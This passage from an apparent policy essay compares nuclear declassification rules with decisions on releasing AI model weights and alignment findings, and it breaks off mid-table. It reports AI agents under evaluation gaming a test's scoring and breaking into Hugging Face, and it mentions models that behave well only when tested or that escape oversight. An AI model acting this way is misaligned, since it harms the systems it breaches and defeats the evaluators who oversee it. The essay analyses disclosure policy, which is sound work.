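Withholding the weights for a year instead of six months barely helps against the faster adversary, who will probably have a substitute by then. Even with no deadline, the defenders would succeed only 45 percent of the time. Doubling the defenders' speed helps much more. A developer with a six-month lead may therefore do more good by paying people to write and install patches than by withholding the weights for another six months.

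Commey warns against treating s = 3 as the same thing as Epoch's average gap of four months, so the match between them is not a good reason to use s = 3 for real decisions. An adversary may steal the weights before any open equivalent exists, or may need months to put a published model to use. The formula also leaves out leaks from the selected defenders and patches that do not work, so the true chance of a head start could be lower.

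### Which policy comes out best?

Commey calculated the costs and benefits of all four policies for 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs, such as the speed of adversaries, the amount of opportunistic misuse and the benefits of open access. The table shows how often each policy came out best, first with the main set of input ranges and then with wider ones.

| Policy | Main ranges | Wider ranges |
|---|---|---|
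| Publish immediately with safeguards | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Defenders first, then publish | 31.3% | 23.7% (by subtraction) |
| Controlled access | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Publish with minimal restrictions | 6.8% | 10.6% |

Commey chose the inputs to illustrate the argument rather than estimating them from data, so the 43.6 percent figure is not the probability that publishing with safeguards is right. Commey also warns that the results depend strongly on the chosen ranges. With narrower ranges, controlled access ranked first only 7.7 percent of the time. The policy that ranked third in the main calculation nearly tied for first in the one with wider ranges.

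The more useful result is that, in this model, the number of unskilled people who would misuse a freely available AI model matters more than how quickly a foreign government could get one. The spread test is mostly about the foreign government. Controlled access won in 25.3 percent of the quarter of cases with the slowest adversaries and 12.9 percent of the quarter with the fastest. It won in 2.5 percent of the quarter with the least opportunistic misuse and 38.2 percent of the quarter with the most.

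The benefits of open access also had a large effect, so a test like the commercial-need test is necessary too. Some users need the weights themselves, not just access to a hosted model. A hospital may be unable to send its records to an outside company, and some safety research requires examining the weights directly. But a hospital's need justifies giving it a copy, not necessarily publishing the weights for everyone. Commey suggests that operators of critical infrastructure could keep a vetted model on their own computers without its developer publishing it.

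The nuclear access permits of the 1950s worked in much the same way, but each extra recipient of model weights adds more risk than each extra permit holder did. An engineer with a permit might have leaked a few reports, while one careless hospital could leak the entire model.

### A spread test in export law

US law briefly included what was apparently a spread test for weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which set export controls on advanced AI chips and the weights of some powerful models. By the usual account, it exempted weights that a developer had already published, as well as closed models less powerful than the best open one. The threshold for control would therefore have risen whenever somebody released a better open model.

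If that account is right, the rule gave foreign publication more weight than early nuclear officials did. In 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission barred reviewers from treating another country's publication as sufficient reason to declassify certain topics. Under the AI rule, a Chinese company could have ended American controls on a whole group of closed models by publishing a better open model. This makes sense if the open model is a substitute for the closed ones, but a model can be better overall and still be worse at the dangerous task that made a closed model worth controlling.

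Under the rule, a company might also have needed a licence to send its weights to a single laboratory abroad, yet it could have published them to the whole world without one. The rule was a test of when to stop controlling exports, and it does not help in deciding when to publish.

The rule was never tested because, as Commey notes, the Commerce Department announced in May 2025, before companies had to comply, that it would rescind and replace it. Controls on chips may still slow the training of new models, but they cannot stop a foreign laboratory from publishing one it has already trained. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, similarly argues that export controls can still work, but only if applied at the right points.

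American policy in 2026 has done little to time the release of weights. In August the White House told AI companies that its voluntary safety testing would not cover Chinese open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. By November the administration was considering making American companies disclose their use of Chinese models. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) describes this as a way to discourage reliance on the models without new restrictions. Disclosure might mean fewer American customers for the models, but it would not delay anyone who wanted to misuse the weights.

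### What developers do before publishing

OpenAI announced gpt-oss and published its weights on the same day in August 2025. According to Commey, OpenAI had first tested the model with adversarial fine-tuning, in which testers retrain a model as an attacker might and then measure what it can do. The military-value test should use this retrained version, because a developer's safeguards do little to limit how much the weights would help someone who can remove them.

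Other developers have let some time pass between showing a model to outsiders and publishing it:

| Model | First outside access | Weights published | Who had access in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 27 July | Users of Moonshot's hosted service |
| GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | About two weeks after the announcement | Selected security partners |
| Mistral Large 4 | 6 October 2026 | 29 October | Users of a public preview |

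The release of GLM-5.3 comes closest to a true defender-first period. Its developer, Z.ai, announced on 14 August that it would delay releasing the weights while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source software for flaws and acknowledged that it could not control how people used or changed the model after release.

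With a two-week delay, at Commey's baseline rates, defenders would have about a 9 percent chance of putting protection in place before publication and before an adversary found a substitute. The delay may still have given Z.ai time to improve its safeguards, which was part of the delay's stated purpose. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary limit with the registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their strongest cyber models. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded by warning about open-weight models with such cyber skills. His warning could be right even though OpenAI competes with these models.

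Mistral waited 23 days. The Tribune reports that during the preview it was testing Large 4 with cybersecurity companies, vetted partners and state authorities. news.at's *Mistral Large 4* reports that the company conceded the model could make real attacks easier and said it had adjusted the safeguards. In Mistral's own tests, the model refuses 96.6 percent of malicious cyber requests. That figure is relevant to opportunistic users, who may give up after a refusal, but much less relevant to anyone able to fine-tune the model.

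When Mistral opened the preview, it promised to release the weights by the end of October. It could have delayed the release if the tests had gone badly, but missing a public deadline is awkward, especially for a company that markets itself as open. The Tolman Committee avoided fixed dates for its more sensitive information and tied release to conditions such as a lower risk of war. A developer could similarly announce in advance which test results would delay publication, so that a delay would look like part of the plan.

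### Small steps

The usual argument for publishing a powerful model is about marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do. Sayash Kapoor and colleagues argued in 2024, as Commey explains, that an open model's risk must be measured against its substitutes. If an equally capable model is already freely available, publishing another adds little danger. This is essentially the spread test, and it keeps a developer from attributing to its model harm that any search engine or older model could have helped cause.

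The common reply is that small steps accumulate. Suppose reviewers approve any model that is at most 5 percent better at a dangerous task than the best free one. Each approved model becomes the standard for the next. After 15 releases, the best free model could be about twice as good at the task as the one reviewers started with, although nobody decided to allow a doubling. Smyth and Tolman's rules of 1945 had a similar weakness, because reviewers applied them to one fact at a time.

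Competition makes this worse. Each developer can justify a release by pointing to a rival's latest one, which is partly why Shevlane and Dafoe wanted researchers to disregard whether rivals were expected to publish. Özcan and colleagues note that one company may consider a model too dangerous to publish while another publishes a similar one after very little testing. Everyone else then measures marginal risk against what the least cautious developer has released.

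Despite this reply, the marginal argument may still hold for a single decision. A developer that refuses to take the fifteenth step cannot undo the fourteenth, and it may deprive defenders of a useful tool. But a government or an industry body is responsible for the whole series. It could set a ceiling on what any published model can do after hostile fine-tuning, regardless of what else is available, and use the marginal test to decide cases below the ceiling.

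A ceiling would bind only the developers who accept it. If someone else publishes a model above it, those developers have to decide whether their restraint still protects anyone. Commey recommends that developers say in advance what would reopen a release decision, such as new foreign weights, a large fall in running costs, evidence that people are removing safeguards or a failure to install promised patches. Any of these could bring a release forward or delay it, but once the model is published, they can affect only the next one.

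## Which alignment findings, if any, should be held back?

Alignment findings are mostly about how a powerful system goes wrong or how to prevent it, whereas nuclear officials mostly guarded instructions for making something powerful. A developer that withholds an alignment finding may therefore leave other people exposed to a danger they could have avoided. The closest nuclear equivalent is health and safety information, which US rules now treat much more openly than weapons information.

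What publication does depends on what the finding contains:

- A report that a system failed warns people. It might reveal that a model deceived its testers or did something nobody had authorised.
- A method for making systems safer lets other developers protect their own users.
- Test materials let others repeat a measurement. They include the questions, simulated situations and scoring rules that researchers use to look for bad behaviour.
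- An account of how a system escaped oversight explains how it got around the people or software supervising it. Readers can use it to close the same gap or to exploit it.

If one paper contains all four, an editor has to separate them, much as the Tolman Committee divided the information about a single substance.

### Forbidden reasons for secrecy

Under the Code of Federal Regulations, at 10 CFR 1045.75, nobody may classify nuclear information, or prevent its declassification, in order to:

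- conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error;
- prevent embarrassment to a person, organisation or agency;
- restrain competition;
- prevent or delay the release of information bearing solely on the environment or on public or worker health and safety.

Officials may not classify information to hide errors or avoid embarrassment, but these bans are hard for outsiders to enforce because they depend on the official's purpose. An official may still classify an embarrassing fact that would also help an adversary, and someone without access to the fact cannot tell which reason led to the decision.

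The health and safety rule is easier to check because it depends on what the information is about, and the presumption lists also treat such information as open. But the rule covers only information "solely" about those subjects. A measurement of contamination in a river qualifies, unless someone could use it to work out how much plutonium a plant upstream had produced. Alignment findings raise the same difficulty. If testers find that a model lies to them in 3 percent of trials, that figure bears only on safety, but the exact wording that triggers the lies could also help someone who wants the model to lie.

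### The plutonium reports

During the Manhattan Project, doctors injected patients with plutonium to learn how the body distributes and excretes it. In December 1946 Hymer Friedell, the project's former deputy medical director, recommended declassifying a report on two of these patients. He thought the declassification guide already allowed everything in it.

The new Atomic Energy Commission soon reversed his recommendation. The declassification officer feared that the report would have "a very poor effect on the public" and might lead to a "devastating lawsuit", according to *The AEC's Reaction* by the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE), which President Clinton appointed in 1994. Later in 1947, a Commission memo extended the policy, telling staff to classify as Secret any document on human experiments that might harm public opinion or bring lawsuits (quoted in Deseret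 News, *Fear of suits, bad publicity fueled secrecy*, 1994).

In July 1947 the declassification officer at Argonne National Laboratory reported that the laboratory's biology and health directors believed releasing the reports on patients given plutonium would not harm the national interest. The Atomic Energy Commission still refused to release them because the patients had not received the plutonium as treatment.

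The Atomic Energy Commission also used a new ethical standard as a reason for secrecy. In 1947 Carroll Wilson, the Commission's general manager, required researchers to have some hope of helping the patient and to obtain informed consent. The Commission would declassify past experiments only if they met these terms. None of the 17 earlier plutonium injections did, so a rule meant to protect patients kept the public from learning about them.

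Insurance and public relations staff kept checking medical reports before release until at least April 1949. According to the committee's notes, insurance officials worried in February 1948 that one report might "arouse some claim consciousness" among former employees. Meanwhile, the Commission publicly maintained that only national security justified secrecy.

The secrecy also restricted public access to safety data. A 1950 report on the injections supplied the data behind widely used plutonium safety procedures, but the public could not obtain it until 1971.

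ACHRE allows that some officials may have regarded bad publicity as a danger to national security in itself. An AI developer could similarly reason that news of a failure would only send its customers to a less careful rival. After about 1950, officials rarely classified the existence of radiation experiments on people. But according to AIP's *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995), ACHRE concluded that the secrecy and later dishonesty had probably done more damage than the radiation. This is a judgement rather than a finding, because nobody can measure those two harms on one scale.

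### Reports of failure

If a developer publishes a report of failure, people who rely on the system can protect themselves, and other developers who train their models in similar ways can look for the same problem. Outside researchers may also notice that the developer has misunderstood the cause.

A report that explains which safeguard failed and under what conditions can help people misuse models that nobody has repaired. This is a good reason to leave out the conditions, but it rarely justifies hiding that a safeguard failed or how serious the failure was.

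Another objection is that the public will overreact. In September 1947, the Commission's acting medical adviser proposed counting medical research as unclassified only if, among other things, it would not cause "mass hysteria". When a company withholds news of a failure for this reason, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the company is just trying to avoid embarrassment.

A more serious worry is that developers who report their failures may suffer for it while those who say nothing do not, so publicity could reduce the number of failures that become known. This is a real problem as long as reporting is voluntary, but it is a reason to make reporting mandatory rather than to permit silence.

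### Methods that make systems safer

A safety method protects people only if developers use it, which is a strong reason to publish it. In *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues consider a field in which 90 percent of developers are very careful, but the other 10 percent may be the most likely to build and release a dangerous system. The researchers use this example to argue against publishing research indiscriminately, since careless developers benefit most from it. But the same example supports publishing a pure safety method, because careless developers need it most and are the least likely to invent it.

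Few safety methods improve only safety, which makes it hard to decide which to hold back. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way of training AI systems on people's judgements of the systems' behaviour, partly as a step towards safer AI. OpenAI later used the technique to train ChatGPT. The technique made language models much better at following instructions, which made them safer in some ways and also far more useful and profitable. Someone who had foreseen both effects in 2017 might reasonably have argued for or against publication.

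The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, adopted one of the strictest policies. In November 2018 it announced that most of its new results would stay internal unless it specifically decided to release them, which made them secret by default, like Restricted Data. MIRI feared that a better theoretical understanding of AI would also help people build more powerful systems, and it wanted its researchers to pursue ideas without first asking whether each one was safe to share.

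At the end of 2020, MIRI reported that this research had made too little progress, and by early 2024 MIRI was prioritizing policy and public communication. Most of the work remains unpublished, so outsiders cannot judge whether the secrecy prevented any harm or mainly hid failed approaches that others might have made work.

Conjecture, a London AI company, published a more graduated policy in July 2022, with separate rules for secret, private and public information. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, cite it as a published example and expect that most AI companies have a similar policy but don't publish it. Outsiders deciding whether to trust a company can examine the rules in a published policy, though not the decisions staff make under them. ACHRE argued that because a government must keep some secrets, people should judge it by "the integrity of the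 rules used to keep them".

Wasil and colleagues note that publication is irreversible, which favours waiting when a method's effects are very uncertain. But waiting also causes permanent losses, since a safety method released in three years cannot help with systems developers build in the meantime. Wasil and colleagues suggest that developers keep findings in private, time-stamped repositories and have a board drawn from their safety and security teams review publication decisions. With such a repository, MIRI could have shown an outside reviewer what it had found and when.

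A developer can also check whether its product staff are eager to use the method for reasons unrelated to safety. If they are, the method probably raises capability too, and the developer should at least compare its effects on safety and capability before publishing.

### Test materials

Developers train models on text, much of it from the internet. If that text includes a test's questions and answers, a model may do well on the test because it has seen them before. Suppose a model behaves badly on 20 of 200 test questions, or 10 percent. If half the questions then enter its training data and it learns to pass all of those, testers will count about 10 failures and report 5 percent, although the model is no safer anywhere else. It might also learn to recognise such tests and behave well only in them.

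The evaluation that led to the break-in at Hugging Face provides some evidence that models use what researchers publish about tests. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident with the AI safety group Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the AI agents used a public paper about the test to guess how the scoring worked. Their guess was wrong, but much of what they did afterwards depended on it.

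The same evaluation also illustrates the danger of a test that too few people have checked. The agents that looked for ways to cheat had usually been given tasks that could not be completed as intended, because of flaws the evaluation's designers had not noticed. Outside checking can find such flaws, but publication does not guarantee that they will be found. The paper was already public, and METR notes that these flaws are not always easy to detect.

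A sensible compromise is to publish a description of how the test works and a sample of its questions, show the full set to a few outside checkers, and release that set once a new one has replaced it. By then there is little reason to keep the old questions secret, unless the new ones closely resemble them.

### Accounts of how a system escaped oversight

Several developers may supervise their models in similar ways, so an account of how one system escaped can help the others find the same weakness. Researchers also need some of the detail to work out whether poor security, poor training or both caused the escape.

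However, a detailed account of how oversight failed may help someone turn a model against its safeguards. It may also become training data from which a later model might learn to exploit the same weaknesses, a risk that does not arise with reports on nuclear weapons. A developer that followed the nuclear distinction between a weapon's safety features and its vulnerabilities would disclose which kind of oversight had failed and how badly, but share the steps that led to the failure only with people who could repair it.

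The disclosures about Hugging Face in 2026 followed this pattern fairly closely.

| Date | Publisher | What it disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-July | Hugging Face | An AI agent had broken into its systems |
| 21 July | OpenAI | Its own models were responsible; preliminary findings and first countermeasures |
| 28 July | OpenAI | The product whose flaw the models had used; access to four accounts on other services |
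| Late July | Hugging Face | A technical post-mortem |
| 5 August | OpenAI | A timeline, in a talk at the Black Hat security conference |
| 26 August | OpenAI | A 37-page technical report |
| 26 August | METR and Redwood | A 91-page analysis of the agents' behaviour |

OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first post that it was sharing preliminary findings to help defenders understand what had happened. It had already reported the flaw to the product's maker. In August it published a general summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and a longer report for specialists, *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The longer report includes OpenAI's plans for stronger isolation and monitoring.

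OpenAI identified its models as the cause ten days after the agents began attacking Hugging Face on 11 July. That was quick after the attack began, but slow given that the behaviour had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months before the break-in, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI learned of its responsibility partly by accident, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and discovered that they were already invalid, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026).

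OpenAI's early explanation also needed correction. In July it wrote that the models had broken in to get the test's solutions, but METR concluded in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the scoring worked, not steal the answers. The difference matters for preventing a repeat, because moving the answers somewhere safer would not remove the reason for the attack. But the basic warning, that models under test had broken into another company, was correct from the start.

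### Who controlled the details

Three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood, worked at OpenAI for six days in all. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI shared more than a thousand complete records of what agents had done. In return, it could remove any non-public information from the published analysis, except for a general description of the investigation's scope and terms.

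METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the analysis notes otherwise. Some of the noted cuts protected OpenAI's intellectual property. For example, the investigators gave OpenAI over 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning but could publish only 30 and had to paraphrase some of the others.

The Tolman Committee accepted a similar reason when it counted harm to patents against release, though officials today could not use secrecy to restrain competition. Companies, however, can legally keep trade secrets and generally don't have to publish their research. Still, readers should know whether a gap in a safety report protects the public or the company's lead. METR's notes make this clear in several places, and other developers could easily copy the practice.

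METR also acknowledges that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outside investigators again affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. A reader who commented on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, blamed OpenAI for insisting on such restrictive terms and wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes. METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggests that narrower ones could establish the basic facts sooner.

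### Failure first, details later

A developer could release each part of a finding on a separate timetable. It would publish the failure and its severity immediately, the remedy soon afterwards, and the exploitable details only once the failure is fixed, if at all.

Under this rule, the Atomic Energy Commission would have announced in 1947 that doctors had injected patients with plutonium without documented consent, and then published its new requirements for consent. If Friedell was right about the report, it contained almost no detail an adversary could have exploited. The Commission would have had to protect the patients' identities, which it could have done by deleting their names.

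OpenAI's conduct in July 2026 was also close to the rule, but the rule needs to specify when "at once" begins. If it begins when a developer fully understands an incident, the developer can delay disclosure by investigating slowly. A better starting point is when staff first confirm that a model has got past its controls, even if it has harmed nobody. Had OpenAI disclosed at that point, other developers might have received a warning before the attack on Hugging Face.

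Some findings do not fit the timetable:

- A failure may have no known repair. If nobody knows how to stop a model from behaving well only when it detects a test, the detail would stay secret indefinitely, including from researchers who might find a solution. The developer should then give vetted outsiders the full records, as OpenAI did with METR.
- A remedy may also make models more capable. The developer could share it privately with other developers first, but it would have to accept that many people would soon know it.
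- The failure itself may be the exploitable detail. If a model drops its safeguards whenever a user makes one simple request, almost any specific description gives the request away. A developer can announce that the safeguards have a serious weakness and restrict the model until it has fixed the problem. It cannot do this for weights that people have already downloaded.

The rule also depends on someone noticing when a developer labels an embarrassing fact "exploitable detail". Under the federal regulations on nuclear secrets, anyone with access who thinks a secret is improperly classified "is encouraged and expected" to challenge it, and agencies must protect the challenger from retribution. The agency has 60 days to respond initially, and the challenger can appeal if it has not responded within 180 days. An AI company could give its staff and outside investigators the same right, but with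 much shorter deadlines, since OpenAI's agents took only three days to get from their first shared message to the attack on Hugging Face.

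## Where does the nuclear analogy fail?

The analogy fails where a difference between nuclear science and AI would make a declassification test give the wrong answer whatever numbers went into it, or make the test impossible to apply. Other differences only change the numbers, so that a test meant for decades has to work in months. The most serious problems for the analogy are that model weights are a working product rather than a description of one, and that a model's dangerous abilities are hard to separate from its useful ones.

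### Bombs need materials

A country that learns how a bomb works still has to obtain fissile material. In the 1940s the United States and its allies tried to buy up the world's best uranium ore. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, a study of Soviet spying, argues that this control on materials might have worked far better if spies had not given the Soviet Union a bomb design that it could fuel from poorer ore.

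Secrecy could also make a shortage worse. In about 1940, American scientists withheld a measurement showing that a common material would work well in a reactor. German scientists got similar measurements wrong and turned to a scarcer material, which they never obtained enough of. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) quotes Quist's view that the German programme might have been significantly different if its scientists had known the American result.

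Soviet bomb builders still had a lot of work to do after receiving detailed information. Spies passed about 10,000 pages of technical material from the Manhattan Project to the Soviet Union. But the historian Michael Gordin, quoted by Rindzevičiūtė and colleagues, says that ordinary supplies such as washers and solder differed between the two countries, so Soviet builders had to establish the properties of their own even in the few cases where they had full American details. The Soviet Union also used the Smyth Report as a checklist of problems and as a textbook for thousands of engineers and workers. A country without such a workforce would have gained much less from the report.

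Someone who copies a model's weights can skip most of this work because the developer has already done it. Nuclear officials wrote their declassification tests to decide whether to release information, not finished weapons. Controls on fissile material and equipment are a closer precedent for weights.

AI also has a material bottleneck. Mark and Scher compare advanced chips to fissile material and new algorithms to nuclear science, and *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* suggests that controls on chips and on information could reinforce each other. The comparison works fairly well for a training method, which is of little use without thousands of chips, but less well for a model's weights, because running a model takes far less computing power than training it, sometimes only a single chip.

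The importance of know-how depends partly on whether the scaling hypothesis is right, which is unsettled. The hypothesis holds that existing techniques will eventually produce AI that transforms society if developers make the systems large enough. If so, reviewers could release ideas fairly freely, because a rival with a stolen algorithm would still lack the hardware, but if the hypothesis is wrong, one idea might let the rival catch up.

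Researchers also need good judgement about which problems are worth pursuing, which *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* describes as hard for a spy to pass on. A paper leaves out most of that judgement, much as a declassified report left out an engineer's practical skill. Reviewers can therefore still apply the nuclear tests to papers on methods, but they must re-estimate what the reader lacks. For model weights, they would have to estimate what a stranger could do with the finished model.

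### Who decides?

After the war the federal government held nearly all of America's nuclear secrets, so a single agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, could apply the same rules to all of them. The commission still had to decide which of its offices would do this. In late 1947 it made one information service responsible for both controlling and distributing nuclear information. In mid-1949 it moved declassification to a new Office of the Director of Classification.

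Quist gives a possible conflict of interest as one reason, because the declassification staff had worked under the person responsible for promoting the spread of information. The Commission also recognised that the work was specialised, and that deciding what to keep secret was as important as deciding what to release.

The separation was modest, since the new director still worked for the Commission, apparently at the same rank as the heads of its other divisions. Staff in the new office had less reason to release too much, but they could still come under pressure to hide something embarrassing. Quist thinks officials probably still kept some documents secret for improper reasons.

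AI developers usually judge their own releases, and their conflict of interest is stronger than in the nuclear case because a release can bring in revenue. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) discusses Anthropic's decision to slow the release of a Mythos model in spring 2026. Nobody outside the company had to agree to that decision, and a rival with a similar model could have decided to publish its own.

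In 2023, Wasil and colleagues proposed review boards for AI developers, each with at least one member from the developer's technical safety, governance and security teams. A board could recommend publishing a paper or model, withholding it, or publishing it with some details removed. Like the change of 1949, this would give a say to people whose job is not to promote the work. It also has a similar weakness, because the members would still work for the company. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that members might fear retaliation for opposing a release the leadership wanted. They let each developer decide whether its board's decisions are binding.

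They also suggest that an outside organisation could eventually run the board. Biologists have some experience of outside review. In 2011, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US health department, recommended that researchers remove details of their methods from a paper on bird flu. Leading researchers then paused some of their work for a year while officials reviewed the risks, and the journal *Science* eventually published the original paper. The advisory board gained time but had no power to stop publication. Some scientists have said they would have published their work whatever it recommended.

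*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, would place independent examiners inside AI companies, modelled on federal oversight of large financial institutions and nuclear power plants. It objects that outside researchers usually arrive only after something has gone wrong, as METR did after the attack on Hugging Face. By November OpenAI had "somewhat embedded evaluators", as the commentator Zvi puts it in *AI #195*. On-site examiners could check a developer's answers to the tests taken from nuclear declassification, such as its estimate of when a substitute will appear. But they would have much less influence if they could only write reports than if they could delay a release.

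The federal government still plays a small part in these decisions. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking companies to voluntarily give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the testing standards are confidential, and that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or say who took part. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House finished the standards by its August deadline but would not say who had seen them.

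The nuclear declassification guides of 1946 were also secret, but the Army could refuse to release a document that did not meet their criteria. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues for verifiable evidence instead of "institutional faith".

New institutions could solve much of this problem, so private ownership alone does not invalidate the analogy, but it does limit what one decision can achieve. The Commission's decision to keep a fact secret bound all the laboratories that worked for it. An AI company can withhold only its own model, and its rivals may be developing the same capability.

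### Is there a narrow area to fence?

The principle of high fences around narrow areas works only if someone can separate the dangerous subjects from the rest. Wasil and colleagues make a similar point about the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to seek them in return for access to civilian nuclear technology, and that bargain required a clear distinction between harmful and peaceful technology.

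In practice, the nuclear boundary was blurred as well. Rindzevičiūtė and colleagues note that it is unclear how much of the supporting engineering and materials science counts as nuclear. In 1952 the Atomic Energy Commission dealt with some of this uncertainty by sorting the research it sponsored at outside institutions into four categories:

- I: clearly open research, with almost no chance of producing a secret.
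- II: research that might produce a secret but could start in the open.
- III: research outside the approved open fields whose results could be declassified.
- IV: secret research.

AI developers could make good use of the second category. Most of their research could begin openly, and the researchers would ask for a review only if a result looked dangerous.

A general-purpose model is harder to divide than a research programme. A reviewer can delete a paragraph about weapons from a report, but nobody can reliably remove the same information from a model because, as Mark and Scher note, researchers still largely do not understand how models work internally. Developers therefore have to find another way to separate what they can release from what they should withhold.

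Data on dangerous microbes and toxins are probably the closest thing in AI to a traditional nuclear secret. In 2012, scientists who had discovered a highly lethal toxin left its genetic sequence out of their first publication but shared it with colleagues who could develop an antitoxin. An AI developer could similarly leave a few sensitive data sets out of its main model's training and give only vetted laboratories a specialised model trained on them. Few ordinary users would notice. However, a capable main model might work out some of the missing information from general biology, so the developer would need to test for this after training.

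Cyber skills are much harder to separate from a model's general abilities. Anthropic attributed Mythos Preview's skill at attacking software to its general strength in coding and reasoning, so there may be no distinct body of knowledge to leave out of a model. A developer can restrict dangerous uses instead, but only while it hosts the model.

Weights have the clearest boundary, because each model's weights are a set of files that nobody needs a classification guide to recognise. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is stealing weights from American companies, and that both parties in Congress would support making companies prevent it. However, restricting access to a model's weights restricts all its uses, from summarising hospital records to attacking software. The restriction is narrow only if the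 developer applies it to a few of the most capable models and offers hosted access for harmless uses.

The principle can therefore work for the weights of the best models and perhaps for some biology data. It fails for a model that anyone can download, because the dangerous abilities are included with the others.

Another approach is to grade whole models. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* proposes hazard levels covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, with stronger safeguards at higher levels. It bases the levels on the Department of Energy's hazard categories for nuclear facilities and on biosafety levels for laboratories. Both are systems for handling dangerous things safely, not for deciding what to publish, so nuclear safety may be a better precedent than declassification for whole models.

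### Months instead of decades

American officials released nuclear information over decades, whereas leading open-weight models are only four to seven months behind closed ones. The Department of Energy can go five years between reviews of a classification guide, long enough for open-weight developers to close a gap of that size eight to 15 times.

Federal rules also usually take too long. As Mark and Scher explain, the White House budget office can spend up to 90 days reviewing a significant draft rule. The public then has 30 to 60 days to comment, or up to 180 for a complex rule, and the budget office can take another 90 days to review the final version. With a 60-day comment period, these steps can take 240 days, not counting the time needed to write the rule and answer the comments.

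An agency that wants to ask ten or more companies the same questions needs separate approval. Mark and Scher say this can take up to 208 days, but the steps they list add up to 268. Their total seems to leave out the budget office's 60-day review.

A rule based on a particular test score could therefore be out of date before it took effect. Congress could shorten the procedure, and the law already allows exceptions for military matters and emergencies. Mark and Scher cite a 2012 government audit that found that agencies issued about a third of their rules without advance notice. But a court can block a rule if the agency improperly claimed an exception, as one did with the government's mask requirement for public transport during the Covid-19 pandemic.

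Individual releases need not wait for new rules. The 30 days in the June 2026 order are a quarter of a four-month lead. Wasil and colleagues suggest that a review board might have two weeks, about a tenth of a five-month lead. They also expected that, at the publication rates of the time, only three to ten major decisions would need a full review, presumably each year. A board with so few cases could work quickly and still avoid the haste of the Los Alamos reviewers in 1973.

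For some research findings, Wasil and colleagues would replace the review with an automatic trigger. The developer would publish a finding from its private repository once another team had published something similar. If nobody did so within a set period, the developer could choose to publish anyway. This version of the spread test takes very little time, but someone still has to decide whether two findings are similar enough, and the least cautious team gets to choose when a finding is released.

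Faster progress therefore shortens the timescales, but the tests still make sense. A developer can still check whether a capability has spread, but it has to repeat the check every few weeks and act on the result before it goes out of date.

### Could the government classify AI research?

A company can apply the nuclear declassification criteria to its own work without any new law. The legal problems begin when the government wants to stop a company or university from publishing.

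Congress would have to act before an agency could classify private AI research. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency regulates a question of major economic or political importance. Mark and Scher conclude that no agency has that authorisation for private AI research. They also doubt that the president could rely on the Defense Production Act, an emergency law meant to secure supplies for national defence.

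Mark and Scher regard the Atomic Energy Act as a ready precedent, partly because it covers private research. But in 1990, according to Quist, a working group in the Department of Energy's classification office recommended removing privately generated information from the Act's Restricted Data category.

The First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, is a bigger obstacle. The government cannot stop publication just by marking a paper secret. It would most likely have to ask a court to forbid publication, and courts presume that such an order, called a prior restraint, is unconstitutional.

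In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers. Mark and Scher take from that case the standard that the government can block only publications that threaten "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. The quoted words come from a separate opinion by Justice Potter Stewart, but the government would probably have to meet a similar standard to block publication of AI research.

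In the *Progressive* case, the government could point to the known effects of nuclear weapons. Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated destruction by AI. The attack on Hugging Face now gives the government a better example, but a break-in at one company is not comparable to a hydrogen bomb. It also provides little evidence about whether publishing a particular paper would cause harm.

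The government might find model weights easier to restrict than training algorithms. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required a licence for an encryption program he had written as an academic project. By Mark and Scher's account, the courts treated his program as speech because people could read and discuss it, but the appeals court did not extend this to code that only instructs a machine. Mark and Scher infer that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms but not weights, though the Supreme Court has never decided the matter. If they are right, the government has the most legal power over weights, which are also the hardest to take back once released.

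Congress could also require developers to get a licence before releasing a powerful model. The table compares licensing with classification, following Mark and Scher's analysis.

| | Classifying research | Licensing model releases |
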